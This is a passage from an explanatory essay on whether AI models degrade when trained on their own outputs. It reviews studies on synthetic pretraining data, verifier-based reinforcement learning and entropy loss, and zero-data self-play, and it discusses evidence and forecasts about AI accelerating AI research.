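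Correct seeding did not make self-training safe. Five of Liu and Han's eight models drifted only slowly, but the other three became incoherent within three rounds. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, ended up writing strings of brackets and punctuation. Its diversity score stayed close to perfect because the strings were all different, so a high diversity score does not guarantee that a model still works.

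Damage can also be hard to see in the usual training statistics. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen model on human-written biographies and then five times on biographies it wrote itself. Perplexity on its training data improved from 16 to about 11. But its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 42% to 32% when it produced the training biographies by continuing the openings of real ones, and to 25%, the same as random guessing, when it wrote new ones from three examples. Some of the loss may come from repeated training on a single genre, since the initial round on human text had already lowered the score by two points. Still, the result is fairly close to what Karpathy described, a model that gets steadily worse when trained on text with no obvious flaws.

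### Mixing model-written text into pretraining

A lab can choose which synthetic data to train on and how much to use. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested how these choices affect the trained model. Their study was unusually large, with more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters. To produce the synthetic data, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages, either in a clear encyclopedic style or as questions and answers, and wrote new textbook chapters on topics seeded with keywords from web pages.

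When the data budget was large, training on a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than on web text. Training on textbooks alone was notably worse. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks did not.

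Much of this difference probably comes from where the text gets its variety. Each rewritten page takes its content from a different real page, so the model needs to supply only the wording. A model writing from a keyword has to supply far more, and the results get worse as the share of such text grows. This supports Karpathy's worry about text that a model largely makes up, but not a general rule that synthetic data makes models worse.

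The speed-up may be partly due to the comparison with unfiltered web text, which rewriting would have cleaned up. More importantly, every model trained for only one round and learned from a larger model rather than from its own outputs, so the results cannot show what would happen if the new models wrote the next training set. However, generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better data, so the benefit does not simply increase with the generator's strength.

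### Learning from a small library

Karpathy's example was a model that reads a book and trains on its own thoughts about it. The nearest well-known experiment is *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), by Zitong Yang and colleagues. They used 265 articles and books totaling about 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, lists the people, places and ideas in a text, then prompts a language model to discuss how particular pairs and triples are related.

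This varies the prompts, so the method does not rely on the model to produce something new each time. A text with 50 such items has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible triples. A model can hardly give the same answer ten times when each request is about a different combination.

Yang and colleagues turned the small library into about 455 million tokens and used them to continue training Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. When the model answered questions about the texts without access to them, its accuracy rose from about 39% to 56%. Each doubling of the amount of synthetic text added about the same number of points. Plain paraphrasing helped much less. Kang and colleagues cite the finding that rephrased text improved performance little and stopped helping early.

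These results suggest that part of the problem in Karpathy's example is the request for general thoughts. They do not show that a model can teach itself, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the text and is much stronger than the model trained on it. Some of the improvement could come from GPT-4 Turbo's better understanding of the books.

*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025), also led by Yang, did not use a stronger teacher. The researchers pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model, then tuned it to write one document when given a related one. They used it to write new documents based on the real ones, and trained a model of the same size from scratch on both. This worked better than repeating the real documents, and it achieved a substantial part of the improvement that came from having 20 times as many real documents.

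This is much stronger evidence against a general ban on training models on their own text, since the generator had no source of knowledge beyond the documents. But the variety still came from a huge collection of real documents, not one book, and the researchers did not repeat the process for many rounds. A fair test of Karpathy's example would give a model a few books, use prompts as varied as EntiGraph's, and train it only on its own writing for many rounds.

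## Self-training in practice and the forecasts of AI progress

AI companies train models on their own outputs, but for maths and programming problems they usually check the outputs first. Karpathy's fourth claim, that collapse limits how far models can improve themselves, depends on how much these checks help and which kinds of work allow them.

### Training with a verifier

This kind of training uses problems whose answers a program, called a verifier, can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, say 16. The verifier compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then raises the probability of the attempts that passed and lowers the probability of those that failed. The process repeats with the updated model and more problems.

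The model writes all the text it learns from, but the verifier adds information about which of that text is right. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a problem are correct. If the model trains on a large, representative sample of all its answers, it will still be right 10% of the time. If it trains only on the answers the verifier accepts, and learns their distribution perfectly, it will always be right, because the filter removes the wrong answers and makes each correct one ten times as likely. Each verdict provides only about 0.47 bits of information on average at this success rate, which fits Karpathy's complaint that reinforcement learning extracts too little from each attempt. But the model could not have produced that information by writing more text.

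A verifier cannot pick out an answer that the model never gives, so variety still matters. At a 10% success rate, 16 independent attempts include at least one correct answer 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81% of the time. If the model gives the same answer 16 times, the figure is 10%. Even then it may learn nothing. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

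advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

When all 16 attempts are the same, right or wrong, every reward equals the average, so there is nothing to reinforce.

Training with a perfect verifier can also use up the variety it needs. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable score for each possible answer, and each training step changes the score of answer y in proportion to

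π(y) · (r(y) − J)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and J is the overall success rate. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, which the model gives 9% and 1% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, but the common solution gets a push nine times as large. The rarer method falls further behind, although the verifier treats the two alike.

### Loss of entropy during training

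Researchers have often observed this narrowing in real training runs. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), entropy drops substantially during training with verifiers, and can fall to very low levels. Larger drops go with a poorer match between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The study identifies three influences on entropy: the variety of the training problems, how often the model trains on attempts by an older version of itself, and a setting called the clipping threshold.

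*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports on a search agent that stopped exploring as the entropy of its next-token choices fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The guide describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successful attempts lowers entropy, which reduces exploration.

Clipping limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. If the limit on increases is 20%, a token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96%, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so the limit holds back rare tokens the most in absolute terms. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it. Adjusting the two limits prevented entropy collapse on maths problems and made the models more likely to solve a problem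 at least once in many attempts.

Karpathy guessed that an entropy bonus was feasible but hard to control, and both guesses look right. Some researchers have added one to the training objective. But high entropy doesn't guarantee useful exploration, and the search agent later had an entropy "explosion" as well as a collapse. The guide describes a high-entropy model's output as incoherent.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

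The loss of entropy would matter less if the model gained new abilities in exchange, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly does not. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

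A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set. It solves 5% of them with one attempt each, but 99.9% with 128 attempts. A trained model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 70% with either number of attempts. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve 30% of the problems, nearly all of which the base model solves when given 128 attempts.

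Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this within a single training run. The success rate with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. This is how collapse threatens training with a verifier. As the model becomes unable to solve more problems, fewer of them produce a correct attempt for the next round to reinforce.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' scores. For 24 of 25 of the hardest grade-school maths problems that one base model solved, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. The pattern was the same on programming problems, where a program must pass every test. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its results slightly, but it stayed behind, so low entropy was only part of the cause. Distillation raised the success rate at every number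 of attempts, which supports Karpathy's exception for it.

Much of the dispute is about what it means for an ability to be "already" in the base model. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would find the right solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but they answer that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024, which is a practical number. But a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts can't do much with that ability unless something picks out the right answer, so training that makes it succeed half the time changes what it can do in practice.

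*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can extend reasoning beyond the base model when it follows a curriculum, typically moving from easier problems to harder ones. If a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts will contain a correct one only 0.16% of the time, so training almost never has anything to reinforce. If practice on easier problems raises the model's success rate to 1%, about 15% of groups will contain a correct attempt, which makes the paper's claim plausible. The clipping results also suggest that some of the narrowing comes from adjustable settings, although a model that outperforms other trained models may still not outperform the base model.

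Yue and colleagues tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters and left open whether much longer training would change the result. Their tests don't justify the same conclusion about the strongest systems of 2026, which have produced results that no one had written down before. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

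These results are evidence against the idea that trained models can only repeat familiar thoughts. It is unclear whether self-training was responsible, because the companies have not disclosed enough about their training methods to separate its effect from the effects of human data, larger models and longer searches.

### Getting variety from programs

Training with a verifier usually begins with a model that has already been trained on a great deal of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two small networks whose parameters are random. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language, and the learner trains to predict the bytes those programs output. The language can express any computation, so the possible variety does not depend on what people have written. The programs also read random input,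 which lets one program produce many different outputs.

The difficulty is deciding which programs to reward. The researchers first considered rewarding outputs that were hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by emitting random bytes, from which there is nothing to learn. Their final reward is, in simplified form,

reward = |∇L(y) · Δθ|

where ∇L(y) is the change in parameters that the output y calls for and Δθ is how far the learner's parameters have moved over roughly the second half of its training so far. Outputs that the learner has already mastered call for almost no change, and noise calls for changes in unrelated directions, so both earn little. The generator also trains on mutated copies of successful programs and on old ones, and a penalty keeps it from straying too far from writing programs at random. These measures all work against collapse.

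The learner's predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily with more computation, although it had never trained on any of them. The training data also improved as the generator developed, with new learners predicting better when trained on programs from longer stretches of that development. This is the opposite of what happens in model collapse. The generator found programs for Fibonacci-like sequences by round 512, while random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average.

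This is a counterexample to the idea that a system must get worse if it trains on its own outputs, but it is a very early one. Cowsik and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They used some natural data to choose the training settings, though not to train the models, which all had fewer than 25 million parameters. On text and code, a simpler method that generates data from artificial grammars worked better. Running programs also can't reveal who won an election or what a particular book says, so Karpathy's reader, who is trying to learn the contents of a book, still needs facts from outside.

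### AI doing AI research

AI systems can also speed up progress by doing AI research, without training on their own text. Collapse would limit this research only if models with less varied outputs also come up with less varied research ideas.

Karpathy, who had complained about coding agents in the interview, ran a small experiment of this kind with a system he called autoresearch. By March 2026 he had left an agent alone for two days to find ways to improve the training of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened the training time. The same changes gave an 11% speed-up when applied to a larger but still fairly small model. Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026.

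Autoresearch resembles training with a verifier, except that the agent changes a training program instead of its own parameters. Fewer than 3% of the experiments led to an improvement, and the measurements filtered out the rest. An agent with only three ideas could not have found 20 improvements. But speeding up one training program is a much narrower task than deciding what to research.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from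 AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

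Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, interprets the public report to mean that Anthropic has already reached "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's own policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause.

### The forecasts and their critics

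The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions within days of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November below 4%. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They roughly mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The decade Karpathy forecast in the interview would end in 2035.

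According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Patel also changed his view after the METR report and now expects superintelligence by 2030. That forecast is compatible with the doubts he expressed in the interview about repeated reflection if progress comes mainly from research and checked training.

The group's forecast combines several methods, most of which extend recent trends. Extrapolating research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line predicts a superhuman researcher in 2027, even if automation brings no further acceleration. Extrapolating employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. If narrow outputs do lead to narrow research ideas, the harm should appear in research taste, and progress in it would then slow before reaching the superhuman level.

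In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's findings, which he had at first largely endorsed, concern only AI research. The forecast also needs superhuman AI researchers to produce AI that excels at everything else. People with longer timelines often argue that this step will be slow because it requires data from other fields. Tadepalli reports this argument without adopting it, though he finds it "generally plausible" that tasks without clear answers will be a bottleneck.

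Karpathy's claim matters most to the forecasts here. A lab can quickly check a proof or measure training speed, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy or a medical treatment worked. If no verifier is available and human data is scarce, the obvious substitute is text that models write themselves, which brings the problems of narrowness. The objection does not show that the bottleneck will hold, because better AI researchers might find ways to learn from much less data or to get useful feedback from the world sooner.

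Tadepalli also doubts that AI assistance caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic may have greatly increased the computing power it uses for experiments, and METR did not rule this out as a cause. In one model he cites, doubling that power relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. He also distrusts the informal staff polls, in which the reported speed-up reached 12 times. By his calculation, even a speed-up of 7 times would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. Answers from a survey of OpenAI researchers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

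Nathan Lambert, the first author of the Tülu 3 paper, made a more general case in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026). He expects AI to become central to AI development but thinks friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He considers autoresearch useful for lowering one measured error, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together, and people do not always find a model more useful when it scores better. The more agents and computing power companies add, he writes, "the more loss and repetition shows up".

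That last objection is the closest to Karpathy's. Lambert wrote before METR's assessment, and that assessment makes it harder to believe that friction has already stopped AI from speeding up research. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and faster work on those tasks does not show how varied the agents' ideas are. A company can go twice as fast for a while by testing familiar ideas more quickly, and a shortage of new ones might show only after it had used those up.
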